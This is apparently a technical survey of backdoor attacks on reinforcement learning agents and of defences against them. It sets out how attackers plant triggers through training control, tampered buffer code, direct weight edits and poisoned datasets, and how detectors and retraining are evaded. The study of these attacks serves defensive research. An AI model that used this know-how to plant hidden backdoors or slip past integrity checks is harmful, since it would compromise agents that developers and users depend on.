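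DGBA leaves the reward function unchanged, but the attacker must control part of the training code as well as the camera image. After each ordinary PPO update, the attacker runs a second update on the triggered images. This update reduces the squared difference between the robot's speed commands and the attacker's target commands, so the network learns the target action without being rewarded for it. The extra update may account for some of DGBA's lead over the other attacks, which rely on rewards. The update alone does not produce that lead, though, because the fixed-patch version also used it and still did worse than BadRL.

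## What changes when the attacker controls the training code or the finished model?

An attacker who controls the training code can teach the agent the target behaviour directly, without having to make it look rewarding. An attacker who controls the finished model can write the behaviour into its weights without any training. Reward caps and rarely tried actions hamper attacks on training data, but they don't limit either of these attackers. *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (AAAI 2026) presents one attack through a software component and one on a finished model, and claims that both need much less access than earlier attacks. The access they need may be easier to obtain, but it lets the attacker do at least as much.

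### BACKDOORL: a winning and a losing policy in one network

*BACKDOORL* (Wang, Javed and colleagues, 2021) attacks agents that play two-player games in simulation. The user either pays a malicious developer to train an agent or downloads one the developer has already trained. The user can inspect the program's structure but can't find a backdoor hidden in a network's weights. After deployment, the attacker plays against the agent and activates the backdoor with a sequence of legal moves.

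The developer builds the agent in four steps:

1. Train a policy that loses as quickly as possible.
2. Write a program that plays an ordinary winning policy until the opponent shows the trigger, and the losing policy from then on.
3. Play this program against an opponent that sometimes shows the trigger, and record the games.
4. Train a single network to copy the program's recorded actions.

For the first step, the developer fixes the opponent's policy and trains the agent to maximise

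$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t (c - r_t)$$

where $r_t$ is the agent's normal reward and $c$ is a negative constant. The minus sign makes the agent seek low rewards, and $c$ penalises it for every step that the game continues. An agent that simply stood still would often lose too slowly. In Run to Goal, where each player tries to reach a line behind the other, a motionless four-legged robot blocks its opponent's path. The trained loser needed 223 steps to lose that game on average, compared with 266 for a motionless agent. With humanoid robots, it needed 54 steps instead of 110.

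The program from the second step behaves as the attacker wants, but a user who read the code would see the branch that switches policies. The fourth step uses behavioural cloning to hide this switch in a network's weights. The recordings do not mark when the switch happened, so the network has to recognise the trigger from the opponent's movements. Wang and colleagues used an LSTM, a type of network with a memory, because the agent must keep losing after the trigger has ended. That memory fades, so the losing policy has to lose quickly.

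Their trigger was an opponent that stood still for a while. The table shows how often the backdoored agent won and lost, next to the win rate of a clean agent against a normal opponent.

| Game | Wins, no trigger | Wins, trigger | Losses, no trigger | Losses, trigger | Clean agent's wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal (four-legged) | 49.9% | 23.8% | 45.0% | 73.8% | 51.0% |
| Run to Goal (humanoid) | 47.1% | 9.9% | 52.2% | 20.8% | 47.4% |
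| You Shall Not Pass | 49.9% | 17.0% | 50.1% | 83.0% | 49.5% |
| Sumo | 28.1% | 10.9% | 29.7% | 34.4% | 35.5% |

The trigger lowered the agent's win rate by 17 to 37 percentage points. Wang and colleagues also report that it raised the loss rate by 4 to 33 percent, but that range excludes humanoid Run to Goal. In that game, the agent lost much less often with the trigger and 69 percent of games ended in a tie, so an attacker trying to win would have gained little. The experiment also did not test a clean agent against an opponent that stands still, so it cannot separate the backdoor's effect from that of the opponent's odd behaviour.

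A longer trigger worked better but was easier to see. In four-legged Run to Goal, the agent won 40.9 percent of games after a 5-step trigger and 5 percent after a 100-step trigger. Poisoning more of the training data also strengthened the attack, reducing the agent's win rate in triggered games from 44.2 percent at a poisoning rate of 10 percent to 26 percent at a rate of 40 percent. TrojDRL, by comparison, poisoned 0.025 percent of its training steps. A developer who trains the agent in private can use the higher rates because the user never sees the data.

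### What running the whole training permits

An attacker who controls the training can label the correct action for the network, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning has no such labels. TrojDRL and SleeperNets have to make the target action bring more reward than its alternatives. BACKDOORL instead trains the network to copy a recording that pairs each triggered situation with the attacker's chosen move. Because this copying step uses no rewards, the network can learn the move just as well when it is disastrous for the agent.

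The developer can also choose a network with memory. An attacker who only edits data has to work with the victim's network, and a network whose input is only the last four frames can't respond to a trigger that appeared 50 steps earlier. The developer can then test the finished agent and start again if the backdoor is weak or the agent plays poorly without the trigger.

An attacker can use an opponent's moves as the trigger without this much control. In a later attack by Liu and colleagues, the attacker supplied an opponent for the victim to train against, while the victim ran its own learning algorithm.

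An attacker with total control over training can't stop the user from training the agent further after receiving it. Wang and colleagues trained their backdoored agents further on 1,000 normal games. The win rate against the trigger rose from 23.8 to 39.0 percent in four-legged Run to Goal, but fell from 9.9 to 5.0 percent in the humanoid version. Another 500 passes of training changed little, probably because normal games rarely contain the trigger and so do little to change the network's response to it.

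A user with a simulator can also search for the trigger. *PolicyCleanse* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2022) trains an opponent to find moves that make the agent collapse. The opponent plays for a while, then stops acting for 50 steps while the defender watches the agent's rewards. The wait helps because an agent that has switched to its losing policy does badly even against an idle opponent. *Plan2Cleanse* (Chen, Chin and colleagues, 2026) replaces the trained opponent with a tree search over possible moves. With up to 1,000 games per attempt, it found a trigger in 99.7 percent of attempts with humanoid agents and 94.6 percent with four-legged ones, compared with about 60 percent for *PolicyCleanse*. Neither method requires knowing how the developer trained the agent.

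### PNAct: changing what the algorithm minimises

The more recent *PNAct* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also assumes that the user outsources training or downloads a trained model. It attacks safe reinforcement learning, in which the agent earns rewards but also incurs a cost for dangerous behaviour, and must keep its total cost below a limit. The backdoored agent respects the limit until it sees the trigger, then continues its task dangerously.

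The attacker first trains two reference policies, one that respects the limit and one that pursues reward alone. At each training step, the attacker samples an action from both. In ordinary states, the agent should copy the safe action and avoid the unsafe one, and in triggered states the reverse. The attacker adds this term to the quantity that the learning algorithm minimises:

$$w\,D(\pi(s), a_{\text{copy}}) - (1-w)\,D(\pi(s), a_{\text{avoid}})$$

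$D$ measures how far the agent's choice is from a given action, and $w$ sets the balance between copying and avoiding. As in BACKDOORL, every state has a label. An attacker who could edit only observations and rewards could not add this term.

The trigger is five vases arranged in a cross, so the attacker can activate it by moving objects in the robot's surroundings. In one task, a simple robot had to reach a goal while avoiding hazards, with a cost limit of 25. When about one training episode in five contained the trigger, one version of the agent had an average cost of 22.9 in ordinary episodes and 55.2 with the vases in place. Its reward rose from 21.0 to 24.3, so a user who watched for falling rewards would not notice the attack. The vases were not hazardous in themselves, since the safe reference policy's cost rose only from 28.2 to 31.4.

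The attack met Guo and colleagues' criteria for being effective and stealthy in 40 of 45 combinations of robot, safe policy and trigger frequency. The average cost had to stay within the limit without the trigger and exceed it with the trigger, and the average reward had to be no lower with the trigger than without it. The criteria set no minimum difference between the two costs, so one combination passed with a cost of 24.99 without the trigger and 25.78 with it, although individual episodes varied by around 30. Most of the failures were in combinations where the trigger appeared in one episode in 25. PNAct's training puts triggers into the agent's observations, although Guo and colleagues call it a "non-poisoning approach". It does not alter the rewards but changes how the algorithm learns.

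### TrojanentRL: a backdoor in the buffer's code

The attacker in TrojanentRL publishes a tampered version of the buffer component and waits for a developer to build it into a training program, so the attacker never has to train an agent. *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* argues that developers rarely inspect such components and avoid changing them, because small changes can spoil training.

During training, the tampered buffer handles most records normally. For a small share, it passes on an observation with a white patch in the corner and a reward that favours the target action. The network then learns the backdoor as it would under TrojDRL's weak attack, the closest equivalent according to the paper. The paper is inconsistent about whether the buffer also changes stored actions. Its main text mentions only rewards and observations, but its comparison of attacks also lists actions.

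The finished agent does not use the buffer, so inspecting the agent alone would not reveal the malicious code. If the developer trains a new network, even with a different architecture, the buffer plants the backdoor again. The paper concludes that TrojanentRL is "robust against all DRL backdoor defenses" that rely on retraining or fine-tuning. The paper reports no test of this conclusion, which follows from the assumption that the defender reuses the infected code. Retraining with a clean buffer should remove the backdoor.

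### InfrectroRL: a backdoor written into the weights

InfrectroRL starts from a network that someone else has already trained. The attacker downloads it, edits some of its weights and uploads it again, for example under a name that resembles the original. The edit takes minutes on a graphics card and uses no training data.

The attacker builds a path through the network with one neuron in each layer. The first neuron acts as a switch. The attacker sets its weights to zero for every pixel outside the trigger's area, so the neuron ignores them. Within the area, the strongest trigger is white wherever the neuron's weight is positive and black wherever it is negative. The attacker then sets the neuron's bias, a constant added to its input, so that only this pattern turns it on.

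Suppose the area has two pixels, with weights of 10 and −10, and brightness runs from 0 for black to 1 for white. In the trigger, the first pixel is white and the second is black, which gives the neuron an input of $10 \times 1 - 10 \times 0 = 10$. With a bias of −9.9, its output is 0.1. If the first pixel darkens to 0.98, the total is $9.8 - 9.9 = -0.1$, and the neuron outputs zero, as this type does for any negative total. Later neurons on the path amplify the signal. If three layers each multiply it by 10, the 0.1 becomes 100, enough to select the target action and suppress the others.

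Without the trigger, the path is silent, and the network behaves as though the attacker had deleted those few neurons. The paper limits the damage to ordinary performance with a theorem. If $J(\pi)$ is the original policy's expected return and $J(\pi_p)$ the return after deleting the neurons, then

$$|J(\pi) - J(\pi_p)| \le 2 r_{\max}\left[\frac{\gamma\delta}{(1-\gamma)^2} + \frac{B}{\sigma(1-\gamma)}\right]$$

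Here $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward, $\delta$ limits how differently the environment evolves under the two policies, $B$ is the strength of the deleted connections, and $\sigma$ is the spread of the policy's actions. The bound is loose. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards between 0 and 1, no two returns can differ by more than 100, but the first term alone exceeds 100 unless $\delta$ is below about 0.005. The proof assumes continuous actions and a simple, fully connected network, so it does not cover agents that play Atari from images, for which the evidence of stealth is experimental.

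### Results on six Atari games

The paper compared both attacks with TrojDRL and BadRL over 150 test episodes. The table gives attack success rates, followed in brackets by benign return as a percentage of a clean agent's return.

| Game | TrojDRL | BadRL | TrojanentRL | InfrectroRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 98.9% (98.7) | 100% (99.7) | 97.2% (100) | 99.3% (100) |
| Breakout | 26.9% (94.9) | 89.9% (95.4) | 29.9% (97.8) | 99.9% (100) |
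| Qbert | 32.9% (78.0) | 49.8% (75.6) | 31.3% (89.5) | 100% (85.2) |
| Space Invaders | 26.8% (95.5) | 99.8% (78.7) | 23.5% (98.0) | 100% (100) |
| Seaquest | 99.5% (76.2) | 100% (92.3) | 96.7% (75.8) | 100% (87.3) |
| Beam Rider | 100% (90.0) | 100% (95.2) | 100% (91.3) | 100% (94.4) |

TrojanentRL's success rates are within about three percentage points of TrojDRL's in every game. This is expected, since the two are nearly the same attack delivered in different ways, with nearly the same poisoning budget of at most 20,000 steps out of 80 million. But the TrojDRL baseline was weak. In Breakout, neither attack did much better than the 25 percent that random actions would give. Kiourti and colleagues had reported at least 99 percent for TrojDRL. The comparison also leaves out SleeperNets and Q-Incept, which had achieved nearly 100 percent in Breakout and Qbert.

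InfrectroRL succeeded almost every time. It does not depend on what the agent learns, so it avoids the difficulties that the other attacks had in Breakout and Qbert. When the agent obeyed the trigger, its return fell by 98.7 percent in Breakout but by only 73.4 percent in Space Invaders, where BadRL's agent lost 95.7 percent. The edit also reduced the Qbert agent's return by about 15 percent when the trigger was absent.

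The paper then applied two defences, SHINE and BIRD, designed to recover the trigger and retrain the agent to ignore it. In Breakout with the trigger present, a TrojDRL agent scored 330 points after SHINE and 275 after BIRD, while an InfrectroRL agent scored 5 after SHINE and 17 after BIRD.

### Less access, or access that is easier to get?

*Beyond Training-time Poisoning* claims "significantly reduced adversarial privileges" for both attacks. This claim involves both how much the attacker can read and change and how hard it is to gain that access, which are separate quantities.

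| Attack | What the attacker can change | How the attacker gets access | Does retraining from scratch remove the backdoor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrojDRL, weak | Observations and rewards | Tampers with the environment | Only in a clean environment |
| Daze | Observations and the effects of actions | Supplies the simulator | Only in a clean simulator |
| SleeperNets | Recorded observations and rewards | Breaks into the training machine | Only on a clean machine |
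| TrojanentRL | Everything in the buffer, and possibly the rest of the program | Gets the victim to install a component | Only with a clean buffer |
| BACKDOORL, PNAct | The whole training process | Trains the agent for the victim | Yes, if the victim does it |
| InfrectroRL | All the weights of the finished model | Gets the victim to download an edited copy | Yes |

TrojanentRL's code runs in the same place that an outer-loop attacker writes to, so it can read and change the same records with the same hindsight. It also has some access that SleeperNets doesn't assume. A buffer that calculates advantages already has the discount factor, which the SleeperNets attacker has to know or guess. Any component also runs with the training program's permissions unless the developer isolates it, so TrojanentRL could in principle edit the network as well.

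SleeperNets requires the attacker to get malware onto a particular machine. An attacker who uploads a tampered component doesn't need to break in, because victims install it themselves, and one upload can reach many of them. But the attacker has to write the code without knowing who will use it. Like the developer of a malicious simulator, they can choose the target action's number but may not know what that action will do.

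InfrectroRL involves a similar trade-off. The attacker needs no access to the training machine, data or environment, but has complete write access to the policy, which attackers who tamper with training data do not have. The attacker also needs a place in the supply chain between the original developer and the user, and the user must choose the edited copy.

The paper's comparison of attacks doesn't show these exchanges. It records whether each attack changes states, actions or rewards, but not whether it changes code or weights, the access that the new attacks add. It also lists SleeperNets and Q-Incept as attacks with knowledge of the transition function, although SleeperNets only adds up recorded rewards and Q-Incept learns its value estimates from the victim's play. It places TrojDRL inside the training process, although TrojDRL's weak attacker can work from a tampered environment.

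### What remains for attacks on training data

For an attacker who can edit the weights, poisoning the training data is a slow and unreliable way to get the same result. An attacker who tampers with the buffer still needs data poisoning, because the malicious code must contain a rule for falsifying records. TrojanentRL uses a rule close to TrojDRL's, but a stronger one could replace it. SpecDRL, the outer-loop attack from *Toward Subspace-Perturbed Trajectory-Aware Backdoor Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, places its trigger in the parts of the observation to which the agent is least sensitive. A tampered buffer could apply such a method without any break-in, at least to the stretch of play it holds.

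Attacks on training data matter most where the attacker can't run code on the victim's machine or modify the model. A developer who trains an agent from scratch, using software it has checked, is safe from all four attacks in this section, but could still be attacked through a simulator running Daze or an opponent that loses on purpose.

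## How realistic is each level of access, and what can a defender check?

An attacker can often get access to a victim's training without breaking in, because developers rent computers, hire outside companies to train their agents, and install simulators and libraries that strangers wrote. Defenders can check each of these routes, but every check depends on something the attacker does not control, such as a separate log or a clean copy of the environment. A check that exposes one attacker can therefore be useless against another who controls the log or the copy.

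### Who could hold each kind of access

| Position | Can read | Can write | Must know about the task | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud company that trains the agent | Everything | Everything | Nothing in advance, since the client supplies the task | The agent itself; all other evidence stays with the company |
| Insider | Most of the code and data | The training environment and reward function | Already knows it | Version history and access logs |
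| Simulator's author | Chosen actions and states | States and dynamics | The format of the actions | Code in every copy, odd transitions in the victim's logs |
| Training library's author | Everything in the training program | Everything in the training program | Nothing in advance | Code in every copy |
| Malware on the training machine | Records in memory | Records in memory | Where the program keeps its records and, for SleeperNets, the discount factor | Files, processes and slower training |
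| Someone who places objects before a sensor | Nothing in training | Part of what the sensor detects | The trigger and where the agent will go | The object, perhaps on camera |

The cloud company has the most power and leaves the client the least evidence. A client who rents the computers but runs its own program can at least copy the logs to its own computers during training, although the company still controls the machine that produces them. *Deep Backdoors in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, a talk at the 2024 Black Hat security conference, warned that users typically assume an agent is harmless even when they outsourced its training or downloaded it from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models.

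*Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* gives the example of an insider, a malicious employee who adjusts a driving agent's rewards so that the car ignores stop signs when a certain sticker is nearby. An employee may already know the discount factor and how the software encodes actions, which an outsider might have to guess. Because the false rewards come from the company's own reward code, recomputing them with that code would give the same values. A reviewer would have to notice the extra rule in the code or its version history.

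Attackers who write simulators or libraries leave lasting evidence, because every user has a copy of the malicious code and could find it and warn the others.

Malware takes the most work because the attacker must get into a protected machine, work out how a private program stores its records, and alter them without anyone noticing. *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* lists similar requirements and calls attacks with these requirements highly impractical outside academic settings.

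Almost anyone can put an object in front of a robot's camera, but that alone is unlikely to plant a backdoor, because a trigger that appears at random during training doesn't change which action is best. However, a person who knows the trigger can activate an existing backdoor this way, even if someone else planted it.

### BAFFLE's objection and the replies to it

In *BAFFLE*, Gong, Yang and colleagues (2022) objected that backdoor attacks on online training require the attacker to alter the environment and access the training process. They proposed an attacker who only supplies a dataset for offline reinforcement learning. They consider this a serious threat because almost anyone can contribute such a dataset to an open-source community.

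Their attack has three steps:

1. Train an agent on the dataset to earn as little reward as possible.
2. Show this agent some of the recorded observations and note the bad actions it chooses.
3. Add the trigger to those observations, record the bad actions with high rewards, and mix the false records into the dataset.

The attacker never has to run the environment. They have write access to observations, actions and rewards, but only in the data they supply. The attack needs many false records. Gong and colleagues poisoned 10 percent of the data, 400 times TrojDRL's rate of 0.025 percent.

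The experiments tested nine learning algorithms on three robot tasks and a driving task. Without the trigger, the poisoned agents' performance fell by 3.4 percent on average. When the trigger appeared for 20 steps, about 5 percent of an episode, performance fell by 47.4 to 64.7 percent, depending on the task. Further training on clean data barely helped, changing performance with the trigger by between −0.9 and +8.1 percent.

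Having the dataset did not let the defender clean it either. Gong and colleagues searched it for poisoned records with activation clustering and spectral signatures, which reached F1 scores of 0.07 to 0.34. The F1 score combines the share of flagged records that are poisoned with the share of poisoned records that are flagged, and a perfect method scores 1.

Their objection fits SleeperNets well because its attacker has broken into the training machine. It fits TrojDRL less well because the attacker, though altering the environment or the training, may be the company that the client hired to do the training.

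Later papers respond by describing other ways a victim might give an attacker access. The attacker supplies an opponent to train against in Liu and colleagues' attack, a buffer component in TrojanentRL, and a simulator in Daze. All three attacks still interfere with the environment or the training process, so they don't refute the objection, but they make that access easier to get. Views of what is practical have also changed quickly. In their 2025 paper on inception attacks, Rathbun and colleagues assumed that attackers could not in practice alter a simulator's source code, but the attacker in their later paper on malicious simulators alters it.

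### Compromises of real software

*Beyond Training-time Poisoning* cites three real cases from 2022 to 2024 to show that such attacks are feasible. Each corresponds to a different kind of access.

In the torchtriton case, an attacker uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public index of Python software. It had the same name as a component required by the daily test builds of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. The installer gave PyPI precedence over PyTorch's own index, so it fetched the attacker's package. The attacker's code then ran on developers' machines, much as a tampered training library would.

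AIJacking is a weakness in how Hugging Face handled renamed accounts. When an account changed its name, an attacker could register the old name and serve files to programs that still used it. This would let an attacker deliver edited weights, as InfrectroRL requires. The paper gives no example of a model replaced this way.

The third case, CVE-2024-3094, was a backdoor in the XZ compression software that let an attacker run commands remotely on affected computers. On a training machine, this could give the attacker the access SleeperNets needs.

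None of the three was an attack on reinforcement learning. The paper names no backdoored reinforcement learning agent found outside research, and it describes backdoors in reinforcement learning components as unexplored. The Black Hat talk's most dramatic demonstration used a simulation of KSTAR, a Korean fusion reactor. A lack of known cases would be weak evidence of safety, because a backdoored agent passes ordinary tests and companies often keep their agents private.

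### Which check exposes which attacker

A victim can keep three records of every action: what the agent chose, what the environment executed, and what the training data contains. The table shows which records agree at the steps an attack falsifies.

| Attack | Executed action matches chosen action | Stored action matches chosen action |
|---|---|---|
| TrojDRL, strong | No | No |
| Q-Incept | Yes | No |
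| Daze | No | Yes |
| TrojDRL, weak | Yes | Yes |
| SleeperNets | Yes | Yes |

The victim can't rely on the simulator to report which action was executed, because a malicious simulator could report the action the agent chose and execute a different one. The victim can instead infer the executed action from the robot's movement, with some uncertainty. To catch changes to stored data, a second machine can copy each observation, action and reward as it arrives and compare the copies with the batch the agent learns from. This comparison would expose SleeperNets and Q-Incept, since both alter the data after the episode. It would not expose TrojDRL's weak attacker in a tampered environment, because the observations and rewards are already false when they are copied.

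The victim can stop that attacker from writing rewards directly by computing rewards in its own code, outside the simulator. This does not stop Daze, which needs no false rewards. A range check on rewards is easier to add, but it catches only values that the task could never produce.

Code review can expose a malicious simulator or library. In their paper on simulators, Rathbun and colleagues recommend open-source or in-house ones for this reason, but warn that reviewers can miss things. The review also has to cover the version the victim installs, which may differ from the public source code. Review works less well for a finished network, because its weights contain no readable rule.

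Isolation limits what each component can reach. If the simulator runs on its own machine, receives only actions and returns only states, it can't edit the buffer or the neural network. The buffer component is harder to isolate because it has to handle the training data. Cutting the training machine off from the internet would block an attacker who sends commands from outside, but it wouldn't stop TrojanentRL, whose code already contains its rule for falsifying records.

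A digital signature shows who published a file and that nobody has changed it since. Checking signatures against a list of trusted publishers would catch an edited model uploaded under a similar name, or a package like torchtriton that came from the wrong source. This check doesn't help if the publisher is the attacker, or if the attacker gets malicious code into an official release, as happened with XZ.

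### Defences that examine the finished agent

A user who receives a finished agent can't inspect its training, but can still test it or monitor it while it runs. State sanitisation, which Bharti and colleagues introduced in 2022, tries to remove the trigger before the agent sees it. The defender collects clean observations and finds the directions in which they vary most. If the columns of $E$ are those directions, each new observation $s$ becomes

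$$\tilde{s} = E E^{\top} s$$

Suppose an observation has two pixels, and in clean play the first changes while the second stays black. The defence keeps only the first direction. If a trigger turns the second pixel white, the defence changes the observation from $(0.6, 1)$ to $(0.6, 0)$, which removes the trigger.

The defence worked in Breakout when the trigger was a white square in the corner, planted with TrojDRL's strong attack. *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* then used the same attack with a missing tile in the wall of bricks as the trigger. The game's rules prevent that gap from appearing in practice, but gaps in the wall are normal, so the defence left it in place and the agent's score with the trigger did not improve.

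BIRD, one of the two defences that InfrectroRL evaded, reconstructs the trigger by looking for unusual rewards, then retrains the agent. In their paper on simulators, Rathbun and colleagues describe BIRD as a test-time method, but Chen and colleagues class it as fine-tuning because it changes the network and requires access to its weights.

In their paper on inception attacks, Rathbun and colleagues argue that both defences depend on the trigger, whereas attacks such as Q-Incept work with almost any trigger. An attacker can therefore choose a trigger that the defence can't find, using the same attack and the same access.

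Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *BehaviorGuard*, propose watching the agent's actions instead. They assume an attacker with complete control of training. At each step, their defence compares the probability of every action, $p_{t,k}$, with its mean $\mu_k$ and standard deviation $\sigma_k$ in clean runs:

$$\text{BDS}_t = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{k}\left(\frac{p_{t,k}-\mu_k}{\sigma_k+\epsilon}\right)^2$$

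The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. If "right" has a mean probability of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.1, a probability of 0.95 is seven standard deviations above the mean and adds 24.5 to the score. When the score exceeds the 95th percentile of clean runs for five steps in a row, the defence starts replacing about half of the agent's actions with ones typical of clean runs.

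Yu and colleagues compared it with earlier defences. The table's recovery rate is 0 if the defended agent does as badly as an undefended one and 1 if it does as well as it would without the trigger. The time covers preparation and 1,000 test episodes. With no defence, the episodes took 14 minutes.

| Defence | Breakout score with trigger | Recovery, ordinary attacks | Recovery, capped rewards | Recovery, four-step trigger | Time |
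|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 14 min |
| State sanitisation | 221 | – | – | – | 2.2 h |
| BIRD | 404 | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 1.3 h |
| SHINE | 571 | 1.07 | 0.72 | 0.88 | 6.8 h |
| BehaviorGuard | 518 | 1.05 | 1.09 | 0.98 | 35 min |

The ordinary attacks were TrojDRL (with strong and weak attackers), BACKDOORL, and MARNet, which targets teams of cooperating agents. The four-step trigger was a patch that appeared in each corner of the screen in turn. BIRD and SHINE recovered less against this trigger, as one would expect of defences that try to reconstruct a trigger.

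The defences also did worse against the attack with capped rewards. Yu and colleagues say this is because the advanced attacks either suppress the unusual rewards these defences look for or spread the trigger over several steps. The first explanation is doubtful here because the cap applies to false rewards during training, and a triggered agent that plays badly after training still earns low rewards.

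State sanitisation also made the agent perform worse when no trigger was present, cutting its Breakout score from 445 to 212 in this comparison. Chen and colleagues found a much smaller drop in their own Breakout tests, from 22.9 to 21.5, so the size of the drop seems to depend heavily on the set-up.

BehaviorGuard's results also warrant caution. Its score ignores the observation, so an agent that confidently moves right for a good reason gets the same score as one that does so because of the trigger. Its replacement actions depend on how many steps have passed, not on what is on the screen. In Breakout the best move depends on the ball, so it is unclear why these replacements should help, yet the defended agent scored more with the trigger than the undefended one did without it. Yu and colleagues have not yet tested attackers who keep the agent's action probabilities close to normal.

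A defender with access to the network can also monitor its neuron activity. In a grid world with lava, *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* trained classifiers on neuron activity from 10,000 clean episodes. The classifiers detected up to 92 percent of episodes with a trigger and raised false alarms in 3 percent of clean ones. That false alarm rate is high if triggers are rare. If one episode in 10,000 contained a trigger, the defender would get about 300 false alarms for each episode that had one.

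To use Plan2Cleanse, by Chen and colleagues, a defender must be able to query the agent and run a simulator, but doesn't need clean data or the network's weights. Its tree search can look for triggers that are image patches as well as moves, and concentrates on those that lower the agent's reward. After deployment, if an opponent makes a move close to a known trigger, the defence simulates several possible replies and uses the best one.

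Plan2Cleanse's advantage over PolicyCleanse was largest when the backdoor was hard to activate. Chen and colleagues tested both methods in a simulated mobile network, on backdoors that responded to their triggers almost always, sometimes or rarely. Plan2Cleanse found a trigger in 94, 91 and 74 percent of attempts, respectively, compared with 95, 48 and 12 percent for PolicyCleanse. Plan2Cleanse reported no triggers in clean agents.

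Plan2Cleanse had mixed results in blocking the backdoor. In the humanoid version of Run to Goal, it raised the agent's win rate against the trigger from 34.7 to 53.3 percent, above the clean agent's 47.0 percent. With four-legged robots, it reached only 31.3 percent, while PolicyCleanse reached 40.3 percent by retraining the agent. Each replacement action in these games required about 2,000 simulated steps. In the mobile network, each one took 50 steps and about 26 milliseconds, which was fast enough for that system.

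The search can only find triggers that lower the reward it measures. When an agent backdoored with PNAct sees the trigger, it behaves dangerously but may earn more reward. Chen and colleagues allow the defender to add safety violations to the reward, which would help if the defender knows which ones to measure.

### When the simulator itself is malicious

Most of these defences need clean data or a trustworthy simulator. Rathbun and colleagues point out that a victim of Daze may have neither, because the attack comes from the environment that would supply the data.

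The effect on state sanitisation can be estimated. Suppose the trigger turns nine black pixels white in 1 percent of the frames. In clean frames those pixels never change, so the defence discards their direction. In the simulator's frames, the variance along that direction is

$$0.01 \times 0.99 \times 9 \approx 0.09$$

with brightness running from 0 to 1. In a game like Breakout, where much of the screen hardly changes, this would probably be enough for the defence to treat the trigger as part of normal play.

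Plan2Cleanse doesn't need clean data, but Daze could mislead it too. When the simulator shows the trigger and the agent takes the target action, the simulator cancels the action. The agent's reward hardly falls, so the search finds no sign of harm. If the defender adds patches to the observations after they leave the simulator, the simulator can't detect them and lets the harmful action take effect, so the search could find the trigger.

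Code review may also miss Daze, because benign simulators often make similar random changes to images and actions for domain randomisation. A defender could automatically search the logs for the link between the trigger, the target action and the random steps, but the search would have to compare many combinations of patterns and actions. At the usual 5 percent significance level, 10,000 comparisons in a benign simulator would produce about 500 false alarms. Rathbun and colleagues expect it to be difficult to keep false alarms low and leave the method to future work.

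A developer could remove this cover by adding the randomisation in its own code and requiring the simulator to be deterministic. Running the same action twice from the same state should then give the same result. An attacker could still pass this test by calculating the trigger's timing and the "random" actions from the state, so that both repeat exactly. The developer would then have to compare the simulator with an independent one or with the real robot, where harmless differences in friction and timing also cause mismatches.
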